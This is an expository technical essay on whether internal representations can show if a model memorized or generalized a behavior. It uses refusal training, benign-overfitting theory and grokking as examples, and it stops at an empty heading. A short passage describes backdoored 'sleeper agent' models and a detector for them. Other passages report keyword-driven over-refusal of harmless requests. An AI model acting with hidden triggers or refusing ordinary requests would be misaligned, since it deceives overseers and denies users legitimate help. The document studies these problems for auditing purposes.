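# Can representation analysis detect whether a model memorized or generalized a behavior?

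## What counts as memorizing or generalizing a behavior, and what can be measured inside a model

A machine-learning model generalizes when what it learned in training also produces correct answers on new examples. It memorizes when its correct answers depend on having been trained on those particular examples. Training rewards correct outputs however the model produces them, so memorization and generalization can look the same from outside. Researchers have therefore looked for differences inside the model, mostly in its representations, the patterns of numbers it computes for each input. The question is pressing for safety training because developers can train only on situations they thought of, and the training sometimes fails in others. Safety training is the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that developers use to make a model refuse harm, stay honest and act within its instructions.

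Suppose developers train a language model to refuse 1,000 harmful requests, and afterwards it refuses every one. It may have stored the requests. It may have learned a keyword rule, such as refusing any request that contains "kill", "steal" or "bomb". Or it may have learned to recognize harm, whatever the wording. All three would produce a perfect score on the training set, so we can't tell from that score which one the model learned.

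### Three senses of "memorized"

One way a model can store the requests is verbatim memorization, meaning it can reproduce the training text. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how language models learn facts, uses the common test of prompting the model with the first part of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest exactly. Looser definitions also accept near copies, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them. Reciting a request and refusing it are separate abilities, so a model could complete a request word for word from its first half and still comply with it.

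Example-level memorization concerns what the behavior depends on. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure it by how much the chance of a correct answer on one example drops when training leaves that example out:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, and $h$ the resulting model. If the model refuses request 417 only when request 417 was in the training set, the score is 1. If it learns to refuse that request from the other 999 anyway, the score is 0. Computing the score takes a lot of compute. Even with a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained between 2,000 and 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70 percent of the data. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023)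 describes the common practice of using wrongly labeled examples as a stand-in. The rest of the data doesn't support the wrong label, so a model that outputs it must have stored it.

Examples with high scores can help a model on new inputs, so a high score is not in itself a defect. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, about 32 percent of the examples scored 0.3 or more, and they contributed about 3.4 points of test accuracy, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. Many were rare kinds of picture, and storing one helps the model classify the few similar pictures in the test set. Likewise, if only one of the 1,000 requests concerns an unusual kind of harm, the model may have to store that request to refuse the next one like it. This is one reason the review *SoK* (2023) distinguishes memorization from overfitting.

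The third sense is a narrow rule, such as the keyword rule, that gives the right answer across the training distribution and the wrong one outside it. By Feldman and Zhang's measure, the keyword model has memorized almost nothing, because if developers removed any one request containing "kill" from the training data, the model would still learn the rule from the rest. People will say that such a model "just memorized" its safety training anyway. They mean that the rule fails outside the training distribution, which counting stored examples can't measure.

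### What a held-out test exposes

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of prediction from examples, supplies the vocabulary here, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set it out plainly in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. The theory then assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution $D$, and defines the true risk as the probability of an error on a fresh draw:

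$$L_D(h)=\Pr_{(X,Y)\sim D}[h(X)\neq Y]$$

Nobody can compute the true risk, or in-distribution error, directly. Developers estimate it by test error, the share of mistakes on a held-out set of examples from the same source that they kept out of training. When inputs come from a systematically different source $D'$, which researchers call distribution shift, the relevant quantity is out-of-distribution error, $L_{D'}(h)$. Low training and test error do not bound it without an assumption about how $D'$ relates to $D$.

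Here is how the refusal models would behave in the pure case, where new requests from the same source contain the same telltale words:

| What the model learned | Training requests | New harmful requests, same source | Harmless request with a keyword | Harmful request without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 requests | Refuses | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| A keyword rule | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
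| To recognize harm | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |

The held-out test detects a model that relies on stored requests, whether it stored their text or only some tag specific to each. It does not detect a model that uses the keyword rule. It also does not detect stored requests that the behavior does not depend on, so a model that recognizes harm and can also recite its training requests passes.

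The held-out set also has to include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) notes that refusal training is unusual in mapping a wide range of inputs to one nearly constant output. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) stripped the harmful part from harmful training requests, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. After training on the original harmful requests alone, a model refused 100 percent of the cleaned ones, up from under 4 percent. It still refused 71 percent when the training mix included ordinary requests.

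*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the general problem with a toy task. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to chance accuracy when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fit the training data, and nothing in that data marks shape as the intended feature.

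Real refusal training produces something close to the keyword rule. *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts for finding needless refusals, attributes them to "lexical overfitting". Kim and Kim (2026) ran the experiment closest to the 1,000-request example. In *Refuse without Refusal*, they trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary ones. The first copy's training data answered the harmful requests with a stock refusal followed by reasons, while the second's gave only the reasons. Both models complied with 2 percent of plain harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The first complied with 39 percent of harmless questions that look harmful, and the second with 71 percent.

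Kim and Kim then attached the stock refusal only to training requests containing one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", compliance on harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88 to 72 percent, but it stayed at 88 or above when they chose any other word. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance on harmless "money" questions fell from 60 to 36 percent when they chose "money" but also fell to 42 percent when they chose any other word. The gap between the two original models nearly disappeared on four sets of harmful requests in disguised or adversarial wording, where they complied at average rates of 21 and 20 percent. "Out of distribution" covers many kinds of shift, so an auditor has to specify which one a forecast is about.

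### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) is the classic demonstration that a training score reveals little about what a network has learned. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard image networks with unchanged settings. One network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set and 9.78 percent on the test set, about what guessing gives. With the true labels, the same network again reached 100 percent on the training set, but 85.75 percent on the test set. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.20 percent of about a million random labels across 1,000 classes. The networks could also fit images of pure noise.

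The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture and photographs and reached the same training score, so the difference between them had to lie in the learned weights, where internal measurements could detect it. These runs are an extreme contrast, however. A network can also fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well on new data (benign overfitting), or begin to generalize long after its training score is perfect (grokking).

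Some signs of storage are visible in a model's outputs. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels and found that they agreed on the training images but disagreed on unseen ones, more so as each grew more confident. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, made small changes to a coding model's input and looked for a sudden drop in performance, though they noted that a drop can also mean the model never learned the material well. Neither method is obviously suited to detecting the keyword rule. Twenty models that refuse based on the same keywords would agree on unseen requests even when they were wrong, and rewording a request while keeping the keyword would not change the refusal.

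### The instruments

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The pattern of activations for an input at a given layer is that layer's representation of the input.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For the refusal model, they would record activations for requests labeled harmful or harmless, train the probe on them, and check whether it classifies new requests correctly. A flexible enough probe can fit almost anything, as we would expect from the random-label experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on model internals, therefore recommends simple probes and a control in which the probe is trained on random labels.

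Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three coding models complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 300 harmful request-and-answer pairs. Probes on their late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97. (AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.) A model that refuses based on keywords could likewise have a good representation of harm that does not affect its refusals.

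Ablation tests for use. Researchers remove or overwrite a component and see whether the behavior changes. If a probe reads harm along a direction $w$, they can delete that direction from an activation $h$:

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on something in that direction, although the deletion may have damaged other information too. If it keeps refusing, the result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

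Geometric summaries describe how close together a set of activation vectors is, how spread out it is, and how many independent directions it varies along. The number of independent directions is roughly the intrinsic dimension, which *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) relates to verbatim recall. Xue and colleagues used a simpler summary, the average cosine similarity (a measure of angle) between activation vectors in the later layers. Harmless questions that their model refused were closer to the cleaned-up training requests than harmless questions it answered were.

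*Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) was an early attempt to separate learning from memorization using a network's activations. It trained a second classifier on activations from the last hidden layer, with shuffled labels. If that classifier still recovered the shuffled labels on slightly altered copies of the training images, the activations must have kept details specific to each image, which is evidence that the network stored individual examples. The test would not flag a keyword rule as memorization, because such a rule doesn't need those details.

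Some measures serve the same purpose but use the weights, the parameters that training sets, which are not strictly representations. Loss curvature measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move slightly away from their trained values. A related version measures curvature around individual examples, and Attri and Guth cite work linking it to mislabeled ones. Another measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates the complexity of what a network has fitted. In a two-layer model that Barez and colleagues discuss, components with high values tended to memorize common word sequences, while those with low values tended to follow simple procedures such as bracket matching. The estimate takes a lot of computation, and researchers have applied this component-by-component version only to toy models.

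### What a useful detector must do

Any of these numbers can serve as a marker, which an auditor computes on familiar data and uses to predict behavior on unfamiliar data. For the refusal model, the auditor would compute the marker on the 1,000 requests and use it to predict how the model responds to a harmful request without a keyword.

The marker has to work without examples of the future failure, because an auditor who already had the requests that defeat the keyword rule could just run them. Barez and colleagues describe an encouraging case from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behavior that a trigger switches on. They built a detector using only "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it picked out triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. But researchers had planted the behavior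 deliberately, and it shifted the activations so much that many directions would have revealed it. A narrow rule that arises by accident may not shift them as much.

A marker of generalization also has to separate models that score equally on familiar data, which ordinary training readily produces. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On pairs where subject and object swap places ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0 and 66.2 percent. A marker that only tracks test accuracy on familiar data could not tell these models apart. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*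 (2023) cites a finding that the models did differ internally, with the better and worse generalizers occupying separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

Finally, the marker has to work on models it was not tuned on. A curvature or similarity score means little until someone compares it with scores from models whose failures are known, and the audited model's failures are not yet known. Barez and colleagues report that a probe from one checkpoint, a saved stage of training, gets worse on another checkpoint of the same model, because the activations may encode the same feature differently. Using a threshold from a different model requires a much stronger assumption than reusing a probe across checkpoints.

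## Theory of models that fit every training example and still generalize

A model can interpolate its training data (fit every example exactly, noise included) and still predict well on new examples. For simple models, theorists have worked out fairly precisely when this benign overfitting happens. If an audit finds that a model has stored individual training examples, it is therefore often wrong to conclude that the model will do badly on new ones.

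*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a classification that Mallinar and colleagues proposed in 2022. Overfitting is benign if performance on new data is near the best possible, catastrophic if no better than random guessing, and tempered if in between. Many papers use "harmful" for the bad end of this scale.

### Linear regression

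Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied about the simplest model that can overfit this way. Each input $x$ is a long list of numbers, and its label is $x^\top\theta^*$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights. If the list is longer than the number of training examples $n$, many different weight vectors fit all the labels exactly. Bartlett and colleagues analyzed the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator:

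$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

The rows of $X$ are the training inputs, and $y$ holds their noisy labels. This solution is a natural choice because gradient descent started from zero converges to it, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes.

Whether it predicts well depends largely on how the inputs vary. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the input covariance, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Set aside the $k$ largest, call the rest the tail, and write $T_k=\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots$ for the tail's total variance. Two "effective ranks" describe how widely the tail spreads:

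$$r_k=\frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}$$

If the tail consists of $p$ directions with equal variance, both ranks equal $p$. If one direction dominates, both fall towards 1. Now let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. Bartlett and colleagues proved that fitting the label noise adds prediction error of order

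$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

This is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constants, if $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of $n$. Otherwise the noise adds at least a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$ to the error.

Take $n=100$ and set all the constants to 1. Suppose that the inputs have five main directions of variance 1, plus a tail whose variances add up to 1. The first five directions fail the test for $k^*$ because the ranks there are at most 6, far below 100. At $k=5$ the rank jumps to the number of tail directions, so $k^*=5$ in each of these cases:

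| Tail directions | Variance of each | $k^*/n$ | $n/R_{k^*}$ | Error added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 $\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 $\sigma^2$ |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.051 $\sigma^2$ |

Training error is zero in every row. Even a predictor that knew $\theta^*$ would have an error of $\sigma^2$ on new labels, because their noise is unpredictable. With 100,000 tail directions, fitting the noise in the training labels adds about 5 percent to this best possible error. With 200, it adds 55 percent, which is closer to tempered overfitting. With 95 tail directions, just enough to fit 100 labels, no $k$ passes the test.

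The full bound also has a signal term, which measures how badly 100 examples distort the true weights. This term depends on $r_0/n$, which is 6/100 in every row, so we can ignore it when comparing rows. It still affects how well the model predicts, because benign overfitting requires a total variance that is small relative to $n$, as well as a widely spread tail.

### Where the memorized noise goes

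A model that fits every training example must store the label noise in its weights, and the example with 100,000 tail directions is simple enough to trace where it goes. Write $t_i$ for the part of training input $i$ that lies in the tail. Its squared length is about 1. Because the tail has so many directions, the tail parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of around $1/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or 0.003. Each $t_i$ is therefore almost a unique identifier for its training example.

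Suppose the label of example $i$ contains noise $\varepsilon_i$. Adding $\varepsilon_i t_i$ to the weights raises the prediction on example $i$ by about $\varepsilon_i$, as an exact fit requires, and changes the prediction on any other input by only about 0.003 times as much. The prediction on a new input is the sum of 100 of these small changes, with random signs, plus the signal. The changes have a total variance of $100\sigma^2/100{,}000$, or $0.001\sigma^2$, which is the $n/R_{k^*}$ term in the table. With 200 tail directions instead of 100,000, the inner products between tags are around 0.07, and the total variance is $0.5\sigma^2$. The other term, $k^*/n$, is the usual error from estimating five coefficients from 100 noisy labels.

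The model has thus memorized all of the noise, but in weights that new inputs hardly touch.

This arrangement is very special for infinite-dimensional data with a fixed covariance. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues fall off as a power of $k$ times a power of its logarithm, overfitting is benign only when they decay just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The conditions are less strict for finite-dimensional data. Even if the main variances decay exponentially, adding a little equal variance in every direction makes overfitting benign, provided that the number of directions grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance is small relative to $n$ but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues consider this high but finite dimension the typical case.

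The result also depends on which interpolating solution training finds. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* considers solutions that minimize other measures of size, such as the sum of absolute weights. Solutions that minimize this sum can give very different results for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

### Signal learning and noise memorization in a small network

A neural network learns its own features, so the analysis can't start from a fixed list of directions. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen et al., 2022) instead constructs data in which signal and noise are already separate. Each input has two patches, like two pieces of an image. One patch is the signal, which is $\mu$ or $-\mu$ depending on the label, and the other is a random noise vector $\xi_i$ that is independent of the label.

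Gradient descent can only add multiples of these vectors to a filter's initial weights $w^{(0)}$. At any point in training, each filter in the network therefore has the form

$$w = w^{(0)} \pm \gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and $\rho_i$ measures how much of the noise in example $i$ it has memorized. A network can fit its training set with either. It also does well on new data when some $\gamma$ are large and the $\rho_i$ are small, but when the reverse holds, its test loss stays large despite a small training loss.

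Whether overfitting is benign or harmful depends on $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$, where SNR is roughly the length of the signal patch divided by the length of the noise patch, and $q>2$ is the power in the network's activation function. Ignoring logarithmic factors, overfitting is benign when this quantity is at least of order 1 and harmful when it is at most of order 1. With $q=3$ and 1,000 examples, the changeover is at an SNR of about 0.1, where the noise is ten times as long as the signal. If the signal were half as long, the network would need about 8,000 examples to reach the changeover.

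In the proof, the outcome depends on whether the model learns the signal or memorizes the noise first. The signal is the same in every example, so all $n$ examples increase $\gamma$, while only example $i$ increases $\rho_i$. But the noise vectors may be much longer, and longer vectors produce larger updates. The time needed to memorize the noise, divided by the time needed to learn the signal, is $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$. Whichever happens first fits the training data, so the gradients shrink and the other coefficient stays near its starting size.

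In this setting, searching for stored noise would be a good test of generalization, since the network ends up either storing noise or generalizing. However, Cao and colleagues' theorems concern data with no wrong labels, and in the benign case the network stores barely any noise, so they don't show a network that memorizes a lot and still generalizes.

### A network that passes from harmful to benign overfitting

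Xu and colleagues proved that the two can coexist. Their inputs come from four clusters in a high-dimensional space. The clusters centered at $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ have one label, and those centered at $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$ have the other. No linear classifier can do better than chance on this data, called XOR data, because each class consists of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. They then flip a small constant fraction of the training labels and train a two-layer network by gradient descent.

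After a single step, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but has close to 50 percent error on new points. Later, it still fits every flipped label but has almost zero error on new points with clean labels. The proof guarantees this later behavior from about a constant times $n^{0.01}$ steps up to $\sqrt n$ steps. Researchers first saw the same delayed improvement in grokking experiments on tasks such as modular addition.

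The first step produces almost pure example-level memorization. The network behaves like a linear classifier whose weight vector is $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Xu and colleagues' experiments used 200 training points in 40,000 dimensions, with 5 percent of the labels flipped. The inner product of a training point with itself is roughly 40,000, while the random parts of two different points contribute only around 200 to their inner product. When the classifier is applied to a training point, that point's own term therefore dominates the sum, and the classifier returns the point's training label even if it was flipped.

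A new point has no term of its own. If it comes from the cluster at $\mu_1$, each training point from that cluster contributes about 1,250 towards the right answer, and each one from the cluster at $-\mu_1$ contributes about as much against it. These contributions cancel except for small random imbalances, so the network does about as well as guessing.

Over the following steps, the hidden neurons that push the output toward the first class come to align with $\mu_1$ or $-\mu_1$ and lose their alignment with $\pm\mu_2$. The other neurons do the opposite. Xu and colleagues plotted these alignments across 100 training runs. After one step, the first group of neurons had nearly the same distribution of alignments with $\mu_1$ as with $\mu_2$, and later they were much more aligned with $\pm\mu_1$. So an internal measurement distinguishes the two stages, even though in both the network fits every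 training example, including those with flipped labels.

Networks do not always memorize before they generalize. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett on the same kind of clusters with a stronger signal. In that work, a network stopped early in training classified new points perfectly, and its training error was close to the fraction of labels that had been flipped, so it had learned the clusters without fitting the flipped labels.

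### When memorization is necessary

In some settings, memorization is necessary for the best possible accuracy, rather than merely harmless. The best-known argument for this is in Feldman's *Does learning require memorization?* (2020), which *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) summarizes. Feldman considers data made up of many subpopulations, a lot of them rare, where the labels of one reveal little or nothing about the labels of another. If a subpopulation appears only once in training, the model has to memorize that instance to get the next one right, as with the one unusual request in the refusal example. Feldman proves that memorization, in the leave-one-out sense that Feldman and Zhang later measured on photographs, is necessary for the best accuracy on such data. Brown and colleagues extended the argument to specially constructed tasks where the model must memorize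 inputs as well as labels.

Cheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without any rare subpopulations. They return to linear regression with more dimensions $d$ than examples, and ask how much prediction suffers if a model must leave some training error. In the basic case, where inputs vary equally in every direction, the cost starts when the training error passes a threshold of about

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2+1-n/d}$$

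With twice as many dimensions as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0002. The true weights would leave a training error of 0.01, fifty times as much, because they fit the rule and none of the noise. No training procedure can reach that error by leaving out only the noise, because it can't separate the noise in a label from the signal. To leave that much of the labels unfitted, it has to discard a lot of signal as well.

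Cheng and colleagues define memorization as low training error, which is a looser definition than Feldman's. The best predictor in their basic setting fits the training examples almost exactly. It uses a little regularization (a penalty on large weights) and beats exact interpolation by an amount of order $\sigma^4$. In the example above, even the best model still makes about half the error of a model that always answers zero, because 100 examples can't determine 200 weights.

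The effect is strongest when labels are clean. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may help explain why overfitting looks so harmless on standard benchmarks. The creators of datasets such as ImageNet often left out examples that annotators disagreed about.

### Rules and facts in one model

English speakers can form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but they have to memorize that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) turns this distinction into a solvable mathematical problem. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training labels follow a linear rule, and the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ are "facts", with labels assigned at random. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts, so it can't distinguish them from label noise. Unlike with ordinary label noise, however, a good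 model must return the right label for every fact as well as apply the rule to new inputs.

A linear model can't do both well. More regularization, up to a point, helps it find the rule and makes it forget facts. Kernel methods can do better. They predict the label of an input from a weighted sum over the training examples, where each example's contribution depends on its similarity $u$ to the input. For the high-dimensional random data in this model, a large class of kernels behaves like

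$$K(u)=a\,u+b\,u^2$$

Two different inputs in 10,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.01, so the squared term is only around 0.0001. An input's similarity with itself is 1, so the squared term is also 1. The linear part $a$ therefore lets the model apply the rule to other inputs, while $b$ gives each training example something like the private tag from the regression example.

With the squared-error loss, Farné and colleagues found the exact balance at which one model does both jobs as well as this method allows:

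$$\frac{a}{b}=\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)^{-1}$$

The best ratio $a/b$ is about 1.06 at 10 percent facts and about 0.19 at 50 percent, so the best share of $b$ is larger when there are more facts. If $a/b is higher than the best ratio, the model can still reach the same lowest test error, but only with regularization that makes it forget some facts. If $a/b$ is lower, the model keeps every fact but learns the rule less well. With the hinge loss, another common loss, no single setting exactly achieves both the lowest test error and full recall of the facts.

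This matters for auditing because models with the same test error can store very different amounts. In one of Farné and colleagues' examples, with 10 percent facts, a linear model and two kernels all had a best test error of 20.84 percent under the squared-error loss, but they traded off recall against test error differently. The best possible learner would have an error of 20.08 percent. Kernel methods fall further behind the best possible learner as data accumulates. With a fixed share of facts and a large enough dataset, quadrupling the data roughly halves the kernels' error, while it would cut the best possible error to a quarter. It is an open question whether any network can match that faster rate and still recall the facts.

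Farné and colleagues also tried the task on real photographs. They trained networks on 6,144 images from CIFAR-10, where cats had one label, dogs had the other, and 1,228 cars had random labels. They froze each network's representation and fitted a new linear output layer with varying amounts of regularization. On an untrained two-layer representation, the output layer with the best accuracy on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce a substantial share of the car labels. On a trained two-layer representation, the best output layer missed fewer, and on a trained four-layer representation, it reproduced them all.

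Both the rule and the stored facts could therefore be read from the same activations. Farné and colleagues do not attribute the difference to depth alone. The design may also have made it easier for the rule and the stored facts to coexist, since only cars had random labels and every test image was a cat or a dog. The task is harder for networks trained on data with corrupted labels within each class.

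### What a detector would have to measure

Finding stored noise therefore does not show that a model failed to generalize. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 requests in the refusal example were mislabeled, and an auditor found that the model had stored all 20. The model might still recognize harm everywhere else, or it might have stored the other 980 too. To tell which, the auditor needs to know how strongly the model's behavior depends on the feature that should decide it, which is the counterpart of $\gamma$ in Cao and colleagues' decomposition.

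Measuring that is much harder outside a theorem. Cao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues knew the signal directions because they put them in the data. An auditor would first have to find a direction for harm, perhaps with a probe, and then test by ablation whether refusals depend on it. Effective ranks are easier to compute, but on raw inputs they don't depend on the labels. The CIFAR-10 photographs have the same covariance whether their labels are true or random, so the ranks could not distinguish Zhang and colleagues' two networks. Ranks computed on a learned representation might differ, but these theorems don't show how.

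The models are also far simpler than those an auditor would examine. Bartlett and colleagues say that their result does not directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because it assumes that inputs are built from independent components. The two neural-network theorems cover two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. The XOR proof requires training points that are nearly perpendicular, and Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which overfitting became less benign when the dimension was small relative to the number of examples. Nobody has shown that a language model's representations of the requests in a safety-training set are nearly perpendicular.

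The largest gap for this question is that all these theorems assume the test data come from the same source as the training data. "Signal" therefore means whatever predicts the label in data from that source. In the refusal example, the telltale keywords would be signal, and a model that relied on them would have a large $\gamma$ and a low test error.

In the regression example, a model can pass a held-out test and still make large errors when the inputs change. Suppose the true rule gives a weight of 1 to one of the 100,000 tail directions. That direction has a variance of only 0.00001 in training, and the minimum-norm model learns about a thousandth of the weight. On new data from the same source, the omission adds about 0.00001 to the error, too little for any held-out test to detect. If that direction then varies as much as each of the five main directions, the same omission adds about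 1. The noise stored in the tail can also raise the error, though this takes a broader shift. If 1,000 tail directions varied that much, the noise would add about $\sigma^2$, a thousand times what it adds through the tail on data from the original source.

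## Grokking experiments on the switch from memorizing to generalizing

In a grokking experiment, a network first memorizes its training data and later generalizes. Researchers can compare its internals before and after the switch, with the same data, architecture and perfect training score at both stages. The XOR theorem shows that such a switch happens for one kind of artificial data. Most experiments instead use modular addition, following Power and colleagues, who first reported grokking in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks.

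### How a network learns modular addition

The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so researchers can train on some and test on all the others.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on 30 percent of the pairs. They trained it for 40,000 steps with strong weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent, but test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100 percent.

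They then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as angles. For a frequency $w_k=2\pi k/113$, it converts $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. Its middle layers combine these values using the standard identity

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

and the matching one for the sine, with $x=w_k a$ and $y=w_k b$. This produces the cosine and sine of the combined angle, $w_k(a+b)$. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to

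$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This is largest when $c$ is the right answer, since adding 113 to a number turns the angle through a whole number of circles.

The network used five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. At $k=14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

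Ablations confirmed that the network depended on these frequencies. Removing any one of them from the output scores considerably raised the loss (the error that training minimizes). Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was mildly harmful noise.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then measured how much of this algorithm was present at earlier checkpoints. They used a Fourier transform to write the network's output scores as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$, and computed two progress measures from this sum.

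Restricted loss is the loss measured after setting everything to zero except the constant term and the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies. It falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to solve the task on its own.

Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. A memorized solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few hardly affects it. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network's answers on those examples start to depend on the trigonometric circuit.

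| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 steps, the network's scores hardly changed on either training or test pairs, while the way it produced its training answers changed a great deal. The jump in test accuracy came only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized solution. (If some training labels are wrong, a network has to keep part of that solution to go on fitting them.)

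At step 9,000, an auditor would have found much of the circuit in a network that still failed on most new pairs. The memorized components affected predictions on new inputs, unlike the stored noise in the regression example with 100,000 tail directions, which hardly affected them. Finding a good circuit is therefore not enough to predict good behavior, because other components may outweigh it.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to other group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects, combined by doing one reordering after another. Modular addition is also a group operation. In the algorithm they propose, the network assigns each element a matrix $\rho(a)$ such that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. It multiplies the two input matrices and scores each candidate $c$ by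 the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is largest when $c=ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the earlier score times a constant.

Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in networks trained on several groups. But which matrices a network used, how many it used and the order in which it learned them varied with the random starting weights and the training settings. In one network trained on the 120 reorderings, one set of matrices appeared around step 250 and the other around step 50,000. A progress measure designed for one network may therefore not work on another. For example, if an auditor computed restricted loss on a second modular-addition network using the first network's five frequencies, the second network could appear not to have generalized when it had only learned different frequencies.

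### Circuit efficiency

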